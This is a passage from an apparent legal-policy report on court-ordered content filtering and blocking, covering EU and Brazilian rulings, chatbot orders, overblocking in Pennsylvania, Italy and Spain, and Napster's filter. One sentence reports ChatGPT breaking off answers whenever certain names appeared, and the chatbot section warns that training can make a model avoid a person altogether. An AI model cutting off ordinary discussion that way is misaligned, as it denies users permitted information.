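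In *Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022), the judges accepted the first part of that argument. The largest platforms receive too many uploads to check by hand, so in practice the law required automatic filters, which limited users' freedom of expression. The judges still upheld the law because of the limits written into it.

The most important limit is that platforms must not prevent lawful uploads, including quotation, criticism, caricature and parody. The CJEU repeated its warning from *Scarlet* and held that a filter that might not adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful content would violate the right to free expression. It also carried over the condition from *Glawischnig-Piesczek* that a platform need not block an upload in advance if it would have to independently assess the content and the copyright exceptions to establish that the upload is illegal. In those cases, the platform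 can wait for a notice from the rights holder.

The directive also gives users a complaint procedure with human review. The CJEU treated this procedure as a safeguard on top of the limit on blocking, so a platform could not justify a careless filter by promising to restore posts later.

These rulings allow a filter that blocks a whole film but not one that has to decide whether a two-minute extract is a parody. The judges did not say how many lawful uploads a filter may wrongly block before it stops distinguishing "adequately", and every filter wrongly blocks some. They were also stricter about what a filter must target than about how it works, since in *UPC Telekabel* (2014) they had allowed a court to let an internet provider choose how to block a site.

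### Checking before publication

On 2 December 2025 the CJEU addressed the subject under a different body of law. Its press summary, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), describes a case about Publi24, a Romanian classified advertising site owned by Russmedia. In August 2018 an unidentified person posted an advertisement there that falsely claimed a woman was offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia deleted it within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it. One Romanian court awarded her 7,000 euros, another reversed the award, and a third asked the CJEU for guidance.

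Russmedia had done what notice and takedown requires. *ECJ Strengthened Data Protection on Online Marketplaces* (Wahl, 2026) explains that, under this rule, a service that stores users' content is not liable if it did not know the content was illegal and acted quickly once it found out. The woman relied instead on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which has no such exemption.

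The CJEU held that Russmedia was a "controller" of the personal data in the advertisement, meaning that it shared responsibility for how and why the data was used. An operator in that position has to work through several steps before an advertisement appears:

1. Identify whether it contains sensitive data, such as information about someone's sex life.
2. Check whether the advertiser is the person whom the data describes.
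3. If not, check whether that person has explicitly consented.
4. Refuse publication if there is no consent and no other GDPR exception applies.

The operator must also take measures to stop other sites from unlawfully copying such advertisements, and it cannot rely on the e-Commerce Directive to avoid any of these duties.

This is a category duty, so no court has to rule on an item first and the company has no example to match. The category is easier to apply than defamation in one respect, because the operator can refuse an advertisement for lack of consent without establishing whether it is true. Recognising sensitive data is harder. Keller's *Seven Arguments for Limiting Russmedia's Reach in European Courts* (2026) gives the examples of a post wishing someone a happy Diwali, which may reveal a religion, and a photograph of someone using a wheelchair, which may reveal a disability.

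The CJEU said in its ruling that these duties "cannot be classified" as general monitoring. In *In Russmedia Ruling, the GDPR Displaces Europe's Rules for Online Speech* (2026), Keller calls this odd, since the court had also decided that the directive banning general monitoring did not apply. She argues that the duties amount to general monitoring under either definition. Publi24 probably has to review every post, which would have counted as general monitoring under older cases such as *L'Oréal v eBay*. It also has to judge for itself whether new uploads are legal, which a platform need not do under *Glawischnig-Piesczek*.

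An essay on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog (2025) reached a similar conclusion and accused the judges of demanding comprehensive monitoring without realising the implications for free expression. EU Law Analysis (2025) was calmer, conceding that the duties did not match industry practice but pointing out that the ruling built on earlier data protection cases, such as *Fashion ID*, and was no "bolt out of the blue". Both views can be right, because a ruling can follow precedent at each step and still depart sharply from the law on platforms.

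Some lawyers read the case narrowly. LexBlog's *CJEU ruling heralded as "landmark" GDPR judgment* warns against drawing general conclusions from a severe breach of privacy on an advertising site. The CJEU did say that suitable measures depend on the context and the risks. Keller would like a narrow reading to succeed but doubts that it will, because the court's reasoning relies on features that most platforms share. Publi24 sorted posts into categories, decided how to display them and claimed broad rights in its terms of service. She also points out that even to find only the worst posts, a platform has to search much more material.

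A more technical argument may have a better chance. The judges interpreted the e-Commerce Directive, but the EU has since replaced the relevant parts with the Digital Services Act. The directive banned member states from imposing general monitoring, while the new act arguably binds EU authorities as well. The act's wording on its relationship to the GDPR is also less deferential. Keller finds this argument uncertain too, and reports scepticism among European specialists.

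The main practical difference between *Russmedia* and *Poland* is that *Russmedia* lacks safeguards. The copyright law in *Poland* protected parody and gave users a way to complain. Keller notes that *Russmedia* mentions no equivalent, and that privacy regulators have sometimes interpreted the GDPR as forbidding a search engine to tell publishers about removals. If that reading extended to platforms, someone whose lawful post was removed might never learn why.

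No follow-on ruling in 2026 appears to have settled the dispute. A case that the German politician Renate Künast brought against Facebook's owner, Meta, may do so. She wants the company to find variants of a fabricated quotation without waiting for her to report them. Keller described the case as still in progress in April 2026. Many platforms may filter more and settle claims, which would give judges few chances to narrow the ruling.

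### Brazil's test of the whole system

Brazil had the opposite rule until 2025. Under Article 19 of its 2014 internet law, a platform was generally liable for a user's post only if it disobeyed a court order to remove it. On 26 June 2025 the Supreme Federal Court held, by eight votes to three, that the rule no longer gave enough protection to fundamental rights and democracy. According to the court's summary, *Responsabilidade de plataformas digitais por conteúdo de terceiros*, in one of the two cases a teacher had sued to have an online community deleted.

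The judges revised their ruling on 17 June 2026. The final text, which TRF6's *Informativo N. 074/2026* (2026) reproduces, combines several points on the scale. Most crimes and unlawful acts fall under notice and takedown. For attacks on honour, such as defamation, a victim still needs a court order to make the platform liable. But once a court has ruled on a statement, every social network must remove identical posts when notified, without a new judgment. Brazil's rule covers only identical copies, while the EU's also covers equivalent content.

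For seven groups of serious crime, platforms must act immediately, without waiting for notice:

- anti-democratic acts, as specified articles of the criminal code define them
- terrorism and preparation for it
- inducing or helping someone to commit suicide or self-harm
- incitement to discrimination, including homophobia and transphobia
- crimes against women because they are women, including content that spreads hatred of women
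- sexual crimes against vulnerable people, child sexual abuse material and other serious crimes against children
- human trafficking

The list is closed, so neither a judge nor a regulator can add to it by analogy. It refers to particular statutes, which makes it more definite than India's "letter and spirit" standard. It can still be hard to apply, because whether a post incites discrimination can depend on tone, audience and current events.

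A company is liable under this part only for a "systemic failure", which means failing to adopt adequate measures to prevent or remove the listed content. Measures are adequate if they provide the highest level of safety that the state of the art allows for that type of service. A single illegal post does not prove a systemic failure, and the ordinary notice rules apply to it instead.

This approach accepts that filters make mistakes, which is a considerable advantage over an order to block everything in a category. It gives platforms less help in deciding how good a filter must be, because the "highest level of safety" changes over time and the ruling sets no maximum rate of under-blocking or over-blocking. A user can ask a court to restore a lawful post, but the platform owes no compensation if the user wins, so removing a doubtful post is safer for the platform.

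The June 2026 revision made some changes in the platforms' favour. Baker McKenzie's *Brazil STF clarifies liability framework for application providers* reports that a company can now escape liability after a notice if it examined the post diligently and had reasonable doubt that the post was unlawful. Users and platforms can also ask a judge to prevent a removal. For paid advertisements and artificially spread content, the court replaced a presumption of liability with a presumption of fault, which the company can rebut. Some justices wanted to limit the proactive duty to manifestly unlawful content, but the majority left that condition out. Platforms had 60 days from 18 June to put the duty into practice.

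By then the government had issued its own rules. Under *Decreto nº 12.975, de 20 de maio de 2026*, a platform is in systemic failure if it cannot prove that it has adequate measures that also inhibit mass circulation of the listed content. The decree makes the National Data Protection Agency (ANPD) the supervisor and forbids it to demand the removal of individual posts. It instructs platforms to consider context, religious freedom, satire and educational purpose when they remove content after notice. The article on the proactive duty contains no such instruction, although the instruction is at least as necessary when software acts without a complaint.

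EFF, the American digital rights group, welcomed the requirement to tell users about removals and let them appeal, but said the limits of systemic failure remained unclear. It objected most strongly to a duty to report suspected criminal content and the person who posted it to the authorities. Machado da Costa (2026) reports in *Governo regulou big techs no escuro, diz ação* that an organisation called ABLE sued in July 2026 to suspend the decrees, arguing that the government had not studied their effects and might drive out small platforms. The ANPD opened a complaints channel in October and said it would normally handle reports jointly, according to *ANPD abre canal para denúncias contra redes sociais por descumprimento de decretos* (Macia, 2026). The ANPD has not yet had time to show in practice where adequate measures end and systemic failure begins.

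### One sentence in five versions

Suppose a court has ruled that the post "Councillor Anna Berg took a bribe from Holt" is false and defamatory. Berg is an invented politician, and Holt is a builder. The table lists successive changes to the post and the kind of order that stops covering it after each one.

| Version | Post | Order that stops covering it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same sentence, posted by another user | An order that lists only the original post |
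| 2 | "Councillor Anna Berg accepted a bribe from Holt." | An order against identical copies |
| 3 | "Guess who paid for the planning chair's new kitchen." | An order against equivalent content, within the CJEU's limits |
| 4 | "Councillor Anna Berg took a bribe from Lind." | An order against equivalent content, however broadly a court reads it |
| 5 | "The court found no evidence that Councillor Anna Berg took a bribe from Holt." | An order against the category "false accusations of corruption against Anna Berg" |

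Version 2 is the kind of rewording the CJEU had in mind in *Glawischnig-Piesczek*. It keeps the name, the accusation and the builder, and recognizing that "accepted" means the same as "took" requires no investigation. Brazil's rule on repeated defamation no longer applies, because the posts are not identical.

Version 3 may convey the original message perfectly to people in Berg's town. A moderator elsewhere would have to find out who chairs the planning committee, learn about the kitchen and decide whether the remark accuses anyone of a crime. That is an independent assessment, so a European court could not order the platform to look for Version 3, though Berg could still report the post or sue over it.

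Version 4 is a new accusation, which no court has examined and which may be true. Only a category order covers it, and applying that order would require the platform to find out whether Lind paid her. Neither *Russmedia* nor Brazil's list of serious crimes would require this, since bribery is not sensitive data of the kind at issue in *Russmedia* and defamation is not on the Brazilian list. But the operator of a site like Publi24 might have to stop a post about Berg's health before publication, even if the post were true.

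A simple text filter gets several of these wrong. A program that measures similarity of wording would probably block version 4, which differs from the condemned sentence by one name, but it would pass version 3, which shares almost no words with the original. A filter that searches for the exact condemned sentence would block version 5, the report that clears Berg's name, because the report contains that sentence. The same filter would let through the reworded accusation in version 2.

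### The same order given to a model

Suppose that a chatbot produced the sentence about Berg and the court makes its order against the chatbot's provider. The narrowest orders on the scale would achieve almost nothing. An order to remove the sentence would delete an answer from one user's conversation without affecting the next answer. An order against identical copies would do little more, because models word their answers differently each time. A model may produce version 2 without anyone trying to evade the order, whereas on a social network somebody usually has to rewrite the sentence.

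For the order to work, the court therefore has to include equivalent content from the start. It also has to say whether the order restricts requests or answers. "Did Anna Berg take a bribe from Holt?" contains every element of the accusation, but a model that replies that a court found the claim false is helping her. Blocking the question would prevent people from seeing that correction. "Write a post accusing Anna Berg of taking a bribe from Lind" is more suspect, and the user has told the provider what the text is for, which a social network often doesn't know. A request to translate a newspaper article that quotes the accusation falls between the two.

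The other versions raise familiar problems. A user could ask for a rhyme about a planning chair with an expensive new kitchen without naming Berg, and a court could not expect the model to recognise her. With version 4, the model itself might invent the bribe from Lind. To prevent this, a court would need to order the provider to avoid false accusations against Berg in general. That is a category order, even though it concerns one person, and compliance depends on the model's ability to distinguish true accusations from false ones.

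What gets blocked also depends on how the provider carries out the order. A filter that searches answers for the exact sentence would block a summary of the court's ruling, as in version 5. Training the model not to accuse Berg would probably catch more rewordings, but it might also make the model less likely to discuss her at all. A judge can distinguish version 4 from version 5 in a sentence, but the provider then has to test whether the model's answers follow that distinction.

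European chatbot providers may not be able to rely on the CJEU's limits. As Wahl describes it, the hosting exemption protects services that store information supplied by their users, but a chatbot's answer comes largely from the provider's own system. The Brazilian decree also covers third-party content and does not mention AI. When the ANPD began monitoring ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other services in August 2026, it relied on a separate law protecting children, according to MLex's *Brazil's ANPD begins monitoring digital platforms, AI tools, app stores* (2026).

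A judge could still borrow the CJEU's requirement that the order itself supply the elements to look for. An order for Berg would state her name, the accusation and the finding that it was false, and add that the model may report the case, answer questions about it and translate articles that mention it. It would also help to attach versions 2 and 5 as examples of what to block and what to allow. Anthropic already writes rules of this kind for its classifiers.

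## How much lawful material gets blocked, and why?

Even when a court describes its target precisely, a company may block far more, because it has to use whatever filter it has. The best counts of blocked lawful material come from website blocking in Pennsylvania, Italy and Spain, though judges gave only some of the orders. In Pennsylvania, most blocks followed letters from the state attorney general's office. In Italy, a regulator runs the system. In Spain, a court order lets a football league have network addresses blocked during matches.

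### A million websites in Pennsylvania

In February 2002 Pennsylvania passed the Internet Child Pornography Act. It let prosecutors ask a judge to order an internet provider to block access to child sexual abuse images, even on servers the provider did not run. The judge needed only probable cause and could rule without hearing from the provider or the website's owner. The provider then had five days to comply. Missing the deadline was a crime punishable by fines of up to $30,000 and up to seven years in prison.

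Prosecutors rarely used this procedure. Providers wanted to avoid the criminal penalties, so a lawyer for AOL, then a large provider, suggested that the attorney general's office contact them informally first. The office sent about 470 "informal notices" between April 2002 and September 2003, covering some 376 web pages. It obtained one court order, which required the provider WorldCom to block five pages. The federal judge DuBois (2004) described how the providers responded, and why, in *Center for Democracy & Technology v. Pappert*.

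Most notices named a particular page, and blocking only that page would have harmed nobody else. But no provider could filter by page across its whole network. Filtering that way would have slowed the service unless the provider bought much more hardware. A Verizon manager estimated his company's cost at "well into seven figures".

Domain-name blocks were cheaper but missed customers who didn't use the provider's own lookup machines. WorldCom sold mainly to businesses and other providers, many of which ran their own. AOL would have had to change 100 machines by hand. When Comcast tried the method, one change took three days to spread through its network, which was most of the time it had.

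Blocking network addresses avoided these problems. Providers already did it to stop spam and attacks, so it needed no new equipment, and it covered every customer. WorldCom could send a block to thousands of routers within minutes.

The attorney general's office added to the pressure by refusing to say whether any given method satisfied the law. AOL worried that one of the state's 67 district attorneys might consider a domain block inadequate. The most precise method was to ask the host to delete the page. The attorney general's office did this more than 70 times, and the host removed the material each time. AOL rejected this method because it did not want its criminal liability to depend on another company.

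Comcast blocked network addresses in response to 125 of the 126 notices it received, and AOL did so for at least 78 of its 123. Many of those addresses belonged to shared servers. In October 2003, at least half of all domain names shared an address with 50 or more others.

Laura Blain, who ran websites for a community centre and a charter school in rural Pennsylvania, lost access to both in July 2003. Her provider, Epix, had blocked the IP address they shared with at least 15,574 other sites because of a notice about somebody else's page. Nobody told her about the block, and she and her hosting company spent days looking for a fault before she called Epix. The town government had just restored the community centre's funding, and she feared that a missing website would damage the centre's relationship with the town. The school could not wait, so she bought hosting for it elsewhere.

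DuBois found that providers had blocked about 1,190,000 innocent websites while trying to block fewer than 400, or roughly 3,000 for each target. That total doesn't include about 500,000 more on the Spanish host Terra.es, which Verizon blocked by domain name.

The figure is approximate. Both sides accepted that the database behind much of it was rough, and nobody checked that all of the million websites were lawful. Nearly all of the total comes from blocks on three large hosting services, and each block affected only the customers of the provider that imposed it. A typical notice therefore did much less damage than the average suggests. But providers could not reliably tell in advance which addresses were widely shared, so they could not easily avoid the worst cases.

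Blocks also stayed in place after the sites they targeted were gone. By the trial, 45 of the sites that AOL and Comcast had blocked no longer existed. The Center for Democracy & Technology, the civil liberties group that brought the case, bought the domain name of one blocked site and used it for a page about the lawsuit. A buyer had no way to find out before the purchase that a large provider was blocking the name.

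The attorney general blamed the providers, since they had chosen the methods. DuBois replied that a reasonable provider would have made the same choice given the alternatives, and held the law unconstitutional.

### Italy's thirty-minute blocks

AGCOM, Italy's communications regulator, uses a platform called Piracy Shield against illegal broadcasts, mainly of football. Under a 2023 law, a rights holder submits network addresses, domain names or both, with evidence of an illegal stream. Internet providers must then block those addresses and domains within 30 minutes. The process is automatic, so neither AGCOM nor the providers assess the evidence before the block, and the rights holder is responsible for its accuracy.

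AGCOM does not publish its list of blocks and has reportedly rejected requests for it. *90th Minute*, by a University of Twente-led team including Sommese and Sperotto, uses a copy leaked online. The team checked it against two lookup pages, one run by AGCOM and one by an Italian provider, that show the status of a single address or domain name. By June 2025 the list contained 10,918 network addresses, of which AGCOM had unblocked only 152, and 18,849 domain names that were still blocked.

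The researchers then searched records of hundreds of millions of domain names for sites that depended on a blocked address or name but were not on the list themselves. They found 7,114 and looked at each of the 1,931 that responded. They judged 510 to be unrelated to streaming and 617 to be streaming sites. They could not classify the other 804, some of which were unused domains or denied access.

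The 510 is therefore a minimum. More than half of the sites that the team could classify offered streaming, and some of those were probably pirate sites that no rights holder had listed, so not all 7,114 can be counted as lawful. But the 510 include the sites of a car mechanic, an accountant, a nunnery and several shops, all unrelated to football. Another 665 unrelated sites had been affected earlier but no longer were. Accidental blocks affected a domain for about 320 days on average.

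Blocking by IP address caused all but two of the 510 cases, but blocking by domain name can also cut off lawful services. In October 2024, a rights holder listed a Google subdomain that supports Google Drive and YouTube, and both services stopped working in Italy for several hours.

Address blocks can affect more lawful material over time. A pirate may use an address for a few weeks and leave, after which the hosting company gives it to someone else while the block remains. At least 24% of the blocked addresses were leased, and one leasing broker found that 250 had since gone to different companies. A Portuguese hosting company lost email contact with its Italian customers and got a replacement address from its supplier without learning that Italy had blocked the old one.

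The evidence on whether the blocks stopped the pirates is weaker. Sommese and colleagues had historical records for 6,630 blocked domain names. After the block, 5,259 of them began using at least one new address, and 4,039 of these used one that was not on the list. In addition, 1,568 of the names started using IPv6, the newer type of network address, and Piracy Shield had blocked no IPv6 addresses. These moves would help viewers whose lookup service ignored the domain block. The figures show that streamers could move easily and suggest that many did so to evade the blocks. But websites also change addresses for ordinary reasons, and the researchers did not compare the blocked names with similar unblocked ones or measure how many people were still watching.

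Supporters of Piracy Shield point to the large number of streaming addresses and domains it has blocked, according to *Live-Event Blocking at Scale*, a summary by Prado, a co-author of the study. That number measures the platform's activity and would rise if pirates kept moving to new addresses and domains. A better argument for the system is that AGCOM corrects mistakes. Since October 2024, owners of blocked addresses or domains have been able to request their release, which should take no more than five days. In TechRadar's *La Liga's war on piracy is breaking the internet in Spain*, Alissa Starzak of Cloudflare, which delivers many customers' websites from shared addresses, acknowledges that the Italian authorities were at least willing to lift faulty blocks once someone had identified them. But the procedure helps only people who know about the block, and without a public list most of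 them have to discover it themselves.

The same 2024 amendment let rights holders block addresses used "predominantly" for illegal activity, a term it did not define, so the law accepts some over-blocking in principle. One AGCOM commissioner, Elisa Giomi, called for the platform to be suspended, but in March 2025 AGCOM extended the platform to live films and television series. In June 2026 Masnick and Moody wrote in *piracy shield*, a collection of critical posts on the news site Techdirt, that they saw no sign the government had acted on the criticism.

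### Match days in Spain

Spain's blocks rest on court orders. In December 2024 a commercial court in Barcelona granted an order to LaLiga, the top Spanish football league, and Telefónica Audiovisual Digital, which broadcasts its matches. The order requires internet providers to block network addresses linked to pirate streams during matches. The blocking began in February 2025, and the following month LaLiga's president said it covered around 3,000 addresses every weekend.

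The lists regularly include Cloudflare addresses. Cloudflare and RootedCON, a Spanish cybersecurity association, asked the Barcelona court to annul the order, but the court refused in March 2025 (Van der Sar, *Spain's Constitutional Court Won't Hear Challenge to LaLiga's Piracy IP Blocks*).

The most detailed measurements are in OONI's *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain*. OONI is a non-profit that studies internet censorship. Volunteers around the world run its app, which tests whether websites are reachable. Its researchers used tests from Spain between January and June 2026. They usually counted an address as blocked on a Spanish network if more than 90% of attempts to reach it within an hour failed, while fewer than 1% failed from a control point in Germany. They then identified which of 9.2 million domain names depended on the blocked addresses.

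Blocking affected about 554,500 domains, or 6% of those tested, at some point during a broadcast. More than 501,000 of them used Cloudflare addresses. On most of the large networks, blocking 4 to 20 addresses disrupted over 400,000 domains within an hour. A single address belonging to Squarespace, a website builder and host, accounted for 18,592 domains. The affected sites included the Australian Senate, a court in Bergamo, several branches of Amnesty International and the Linux Mint software project.

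These figures may overstate how much lawful material was blocked. They include the pirate sites LaLiga was targeting, and they count a domain even if only one provider blocked it for an hour. Some domains also had other addresses that may have kept working. The researchers began recording which domains used which addresses only in May, so they had to apply those records to the earlier months. The figures may also leave out some blocked domains, because OONI could detect blocks only on addresses its volunteers happened to test, and it believes it missed some. Cloudflare paid for part of the research.

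LaLiga has questioned the method and says that its blocks have judicial backing and are not indiscriminate. They do have judicial backing, but that does not show how many sites they affect. Even if the true figure were a tenth of OONI's estimate, most of the affected domains would almost certainly be unrelated to football. A fairer defence is that the blocks are short, usually starting just before a match and ending soon after it. A site in Spain is therefore blocked on some evenings and weekends, while one in Italy can be blocked for most of a year.

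Those hours can still be valuable to a site. In Omnes' *Soccer and collateral damage* (2025), the editors of a lawful magazine complained that the main Spanish providers made their website unavailable every weekend, especially when Real Madrid or Barcelona played. Van der Sar's *Movistar Blocks Its Own Support Forum Under LaLiga Anti-Piracy Order* reports that in November 2026 the blocks cut off the customer support forum of Movistar, Telefónica's internet provider. A sister company had helped obtain the order. The forum used Cloudflare on the Saturday and had moved to Amazon by the Sunday, a switch few small websites could make so quickly.

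The owners of affected sites have had little success in court. Cloudflare complained to the US government that they had "no judicial opportunity for remedy", according to TorrentFreak's *DDoS Guard*. On 27 November 2026 Spain's Constitutional Court declined to hear RootedCON's case because it lacked special constitutional significance. ADSLZone's *El Constitucional se pronuncia sobre los bloqueos de LaLiga* (2026) reports that the court also rejected Cloudflare's appeal. The court did not rule on whether the blocks were lawful or proportionate. The blocks had resumed with the new season in September, according to Camiña's *¿Tienes problemas de conexión cuando hay partido?* (2026), and they continue.

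### Targets that are too coarse

Most of the overblocking in these three places came from blocks on addresses that lawful sites shared with the targets. This would happen even if no company acted out of fear and judges worded their orders carefully. Providers in Italy and Spain have little discretion, because the rights holder gives them the address to block.

Domains are also much more likely to share an IP address than they used to be. In Pennsylvania's case, an expert found that roughly one in twelve domains in his 2003 database had an address to themselves, or about 2.5 million of 29.5 million. Habib, Singanamalla and colleagues, in *On IP Addresses as Identifiers of Internet Users and Services*, now put the share below 0.2% and found single addresses that served millions of domains. One of the researchers works for Cloudflare, which has an interest in the result, and the two datasets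 are not strictly comparable. Sharing has still clearly increased, since addresses of the older type (IPv4) are scarce and expensive.

Courts themselves have sometimes ordered blocks broad enough to cover lawful sites. Habib and colleagues recount that in 2022 Austrian courts told internet providers to block several IP addresses that turned out to belong to Cloudflare, which cut people in Austria off from thousands of unrelated websites.

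In an earlier Turkish case, the judges knew that the block would be broad. In 2009 a court ordered a block on a website whose owner was accused of insulting the memory of Atatürk, the founder of the Turkish republic. The site was on Google Sites, a free hosting service. The telecommunications authority said it could not block only that site, so the court extended the order to all of Google Sites. Ahmet Yıldırım, a student who kept his academic work there, could no longer reach his own page. In *Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights held that this violated his freedom of expression. It criticised the Turkish judges for failing to consider whether a narrower measure was possible and how much other material would be blocked.

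A judge can usually ask how much lawful material an order will block before signing it. The EU's intellectual property office has recommended excluding IP addresses known to be used for shared hosting and limiting blocks to the duration of the live event. Spain follows the second recommendation but evidently not the first. If a court follows both, pirates can hide on shared addresses, which a provider cannot block without also blocking the other sites hosted there. The court then has to act against the hosting company or accept that some streams will stay up.

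### Companies that protect themselves

Even a company with a precise tool may block lawful material because it fears the penalty for missing something unlawful. Lawyers call this "collateral censorship". Michael Meyerson, an American law professor, used the term in 1995, and Jack Balkin of Yale Law School developed it from 1999. Balkin applied it to cases where the state holds one party liable for another's speech and the first party responds by silencing the second. A newspaper will often defend its own article because it cares about the story, but an internet provider seldom has a comparable reason to defend a stranger's website.

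A short calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that a company is deciding whether to carry an item. Let *p* be the chance that the item is unlawful, *L* the penalty for carrying it if it is, and *V* the value to the company of carrying it if it is lawful. If the company carries the item, its expected penalty is *p* × *L*. If it blocks the item, it gives up an expected value of (1 − *p*) × *V*. It therefore does better to block when

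*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *V*.

Moving the terms with *p* to one side gives *p* × (*V* + *L*) > *V*, so the company should block whenever

*p* > *V* / (*V* + *L*).

Suppose the penalty is 100,000 and a lawful item is worth 1. The threshold is then 1/100,001, or about 0.001%, so a company that followed the rule would block an item with a 99.99% chance of being lawful. The table shows how the threshold changes with the penalty.

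| Penalty *L*, if *V* = 1 | Block if the chance of illegality exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 100 | About 1% |
| 10,000 | About 0.01% |
| 100,000 | About 0.001% |

*L* has to reflect the chance of enforcement. If prosecutors pursue only one violation in a thousand, a penalty of 100,000 becomes an expected loss of 100 for a company that cares only about money, and the threshold rises to about 1%. Prison terms and bad publicity lower the threshold again.

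*V* is an item's value to the company, which may be far less than its value to others. Epix lost almost nothing when Blain's two sites disappeared, while she lost a way to reach the officials who funded the community centre. Blocking an item unseen costs the company at most *V*, so it has no reason to pay more than *V* to have someone check it. Blocking a whole name or subject is cheaper still, which may be why ChatGPT once broke off its answers whenever certain people's names came up.

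A legislator can raise the threshold by penalising wrongful blocks too. If the company owes *W* for blocking a lawful item, the threshold becomes (*V* + *W*) / (*V* + *W* + *L*). In the example, *W* would have to be 99,999 to bring the threshold back to 50%. Brazil gives users no compensation for wrongful removals, so *W* is in effect zero there.

The rule also covers shared addresses. If a page that is certainly unlawful shares an address with *n* lawful sites, the company loses *n* × *V* by blocking the address. With the same numbers, the company would block the address unless more than 100,000 lawful sites shared it.

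### How well the rule fits

AOL behaved roughly as this calculation predicts. It believed prosecutors would charge it if it ignored an informal notice, and it blocked addresses that hundreds of other sites used. But it objected to blocking Terra.es and another online community because that would have cut off hundreds of thousands of sites, and the attorney general's office did not insist. Comcast blocked two hosts with more than 300,000 sites each. It may not have known the number, since DuBois found that a provider had no reliable technical way to count the sites behind an address. On the two or three occasions when Comcast worried about innocent sites, it contacted the host instead.

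WorldCom received ten informal notices and acted on none of them, which seems to contradict the rule. It told the attorney general's office that it would obey a court order. Its lawyers had a good reason to wait, since the criminal penalties applied only to providers that disobeyed an order. Ignoring a notice therefore carried almost no penalty, apart from a hostile press release that the office later issued. AOL and WorldCom faced the same law but estimated *L* very differently.

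WorldCom also asked the office to have the judge list network addresses instead of pages, so that any over-blocking would be the court's decision. The judge listed pages anyway. WorldCom got three of the five pages removed by contacting their hosts and blocked the network addresses of the other two.

Epix shows how much uncertainty about what the law requires can contribute to overblocking. It had used both address and domain blocks to comply with some notices. After Blain's complaint, its staff spoke to the attorney general's office and concluded that domain blocks alone were enough. Epix then removed its address blocks, although the statute and its penalties had not changed. If the office had approved the narrower method at the start, Epix might never have blocked her sites.

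Experiments with false complaints provide a more direct test. In 2004 Sjoera Nas of the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom placed a text by the nineteenth-century author Multatuli, long out of copyright, with ten Dutch hosting providers. She then complained about it in the name of an invented society that claimed to own the rights, and seven of the providers removed it. The rule explains these removals well, because one customer's page was worth little and a copyright claim might have been expensive. It does not explain why the other three left the text up. Some companies employ people who read complaints properly, and some value a reputation for standing by their customers.

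A larger American study, *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016) by Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield, mainly measured the quality of complaints. It examined a sample drawn from more than 108 million copyright removal requests. About 4% of the requests pointed to material that plainly did not match the copyrighted work, and more than a quarter raised other doubts about their validity. These percentages do not show how often companies complied, but some services told the researchers they removed material even when they doubted the claim, because they were afraid of losing their legal protection.

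Germany's result fits the rule least well. Its Network Enforcement Act of 2017 gave large social networks 24 hours to remove manifestly unlawful posts after a complaint, with fines of up to 50 million euros. In their own reports for the first half of 2018, YouTube said it had removed about 27% of reported items, Facebook 21% and Twitter 11%. Many critics had expected the companies to delete almost anything users reported.

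Those rates show that a very large maximum fine need not lead to wholesale deletion, though they don't prove that the companies judged posts correctly, since many complaints may have been baseless and some of the removals may have been wrong. The most likely reason is that the German fines were for systematic failures in handling complaints, so a company risked little by keeping one doubtful post. Brazil's systemic failure test should have a similar effect on platforms there. An order that punishes a company for each item it misses gives it much more reason to block material it is unsure about.

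## How do people get round filters, and can a court demand one that never fails?

A filter that blocks lawful material can still miss much of its target, because people rename files, hide where they are or go to another site. Courts have disagreed about how much of this a company must prevent. In 2001 an American judge kept the music service Napster from reopening because its new filter still let through some of the songs it was meant to block, though less than 1%. European courts have since approved blocks that only make access harder.

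### Napster's list of songs

Napster, launched in July 1999, let people copy music directly from one another's computers. The files stayed on users' machines, while Napster kept a searchable index of the file names available from everyone logged on at that moment. After eighteen months it had close to 80 million registered users, according to *Free Culture* (Lessig, 2004). Record companies, music publishers and musicians sued Napster.

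A first injunction made Napster responsible for keeping all of the plaintiffs' works off the system. In February 2001 an appeal court held that this was too broad and that the two sides had to share the task. The trial judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, issued new orders the following month. Her order in *Metallica v. Napster, Inc* (2001), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, covered the band Metallica and the rapper Dr. Dre. For each work, they had to give Napster the title, the artist and the name of at least one file on the system that contained it, and certify that they owned the rights. Napster then had three business days to remove such files from its index. It also had to check the names of every user's files at login.

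Napster users could give a file any name, and the file left the index when they logged off. Patel therefore thought an order that relied on copyright owners to identify each file would be "illusory". She told both sides to use reasonable measures to find variant names and spellings. If Napster could find a file by searching its index for the listed works, she would treat Napster as knowing about that file. Owners could also list recordings before release if piracy was likely, and Napster then had to block even the first copy.

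### Respelled names

Napster's filter hid any file whose name contained both the artist and title of a listed song. In its first report to the court, Napster (2001) said it had entered some 26,000 artist-title pairs. By its third report, dated 3 April, Napster (2001) had blocked 311,504 pairs and about 1.7 million individual file names.

Users responded by misspelling artists' names and song titles. The record companies found "John Llennon", "Penny Llane" and "Hey 2 Jude", and a copy of "Eight Days a Week" with an insult to their trade association in the middle of the title. The companies also found songs by searching for "Elivs". A company called Aimster distributed a program that converted file names into Pig Latin, a children's code that moves the start of each word to the end.

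People who disguise a file to get it past a filter still need others to find it. Napster argued that a name altered enough to escape all its filters would look so unlike the original that nobody would share the file. This is plausible when one person invents a spelling, but not when people use a code such as Pig Latin, because the person offering the song and the person searching for it apply the same rule and get the same name.

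Napster paid $750,000 for six months' use of a database of variant names and misspellings. It hired 15 people to find more and put about 30% of its workforce on the task. It made the filter ignore added numbers, blocked searches for listed songs, threatened to expel users who disguised file names and persuaded Aimster to withdraw its program. The average user offered 220 songs before the filter and less than half as many after it.

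Some of the songs that disappeared were lawful. For example, to catch misspellings of Jimi Hendrix's "Purple Haze", Napster might block every file with "Jimi" and "Purple" in its name. The record companies had also used an automated search to generate millions of file names for blocking, without checking that each file contained the right song. Napster's expert found that about a tenth of roughly 8 million names appeared to belong to something else. A notice for the Beach Boys' "Fun, Fun, Fun" listed a Vengaboys song that someone had saved in a folder called "fun stuff".

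Napster said it had wrongly blocked potentially hundreds of thousands of works, including music by artists who had chosen to share it. Napster had an interest in giving a high figure, but the record companies had argued that it should block infringing files even at the risk of some over-filtering. The mismatched notices show how easily over-filtering could happen.

### From names to sounds

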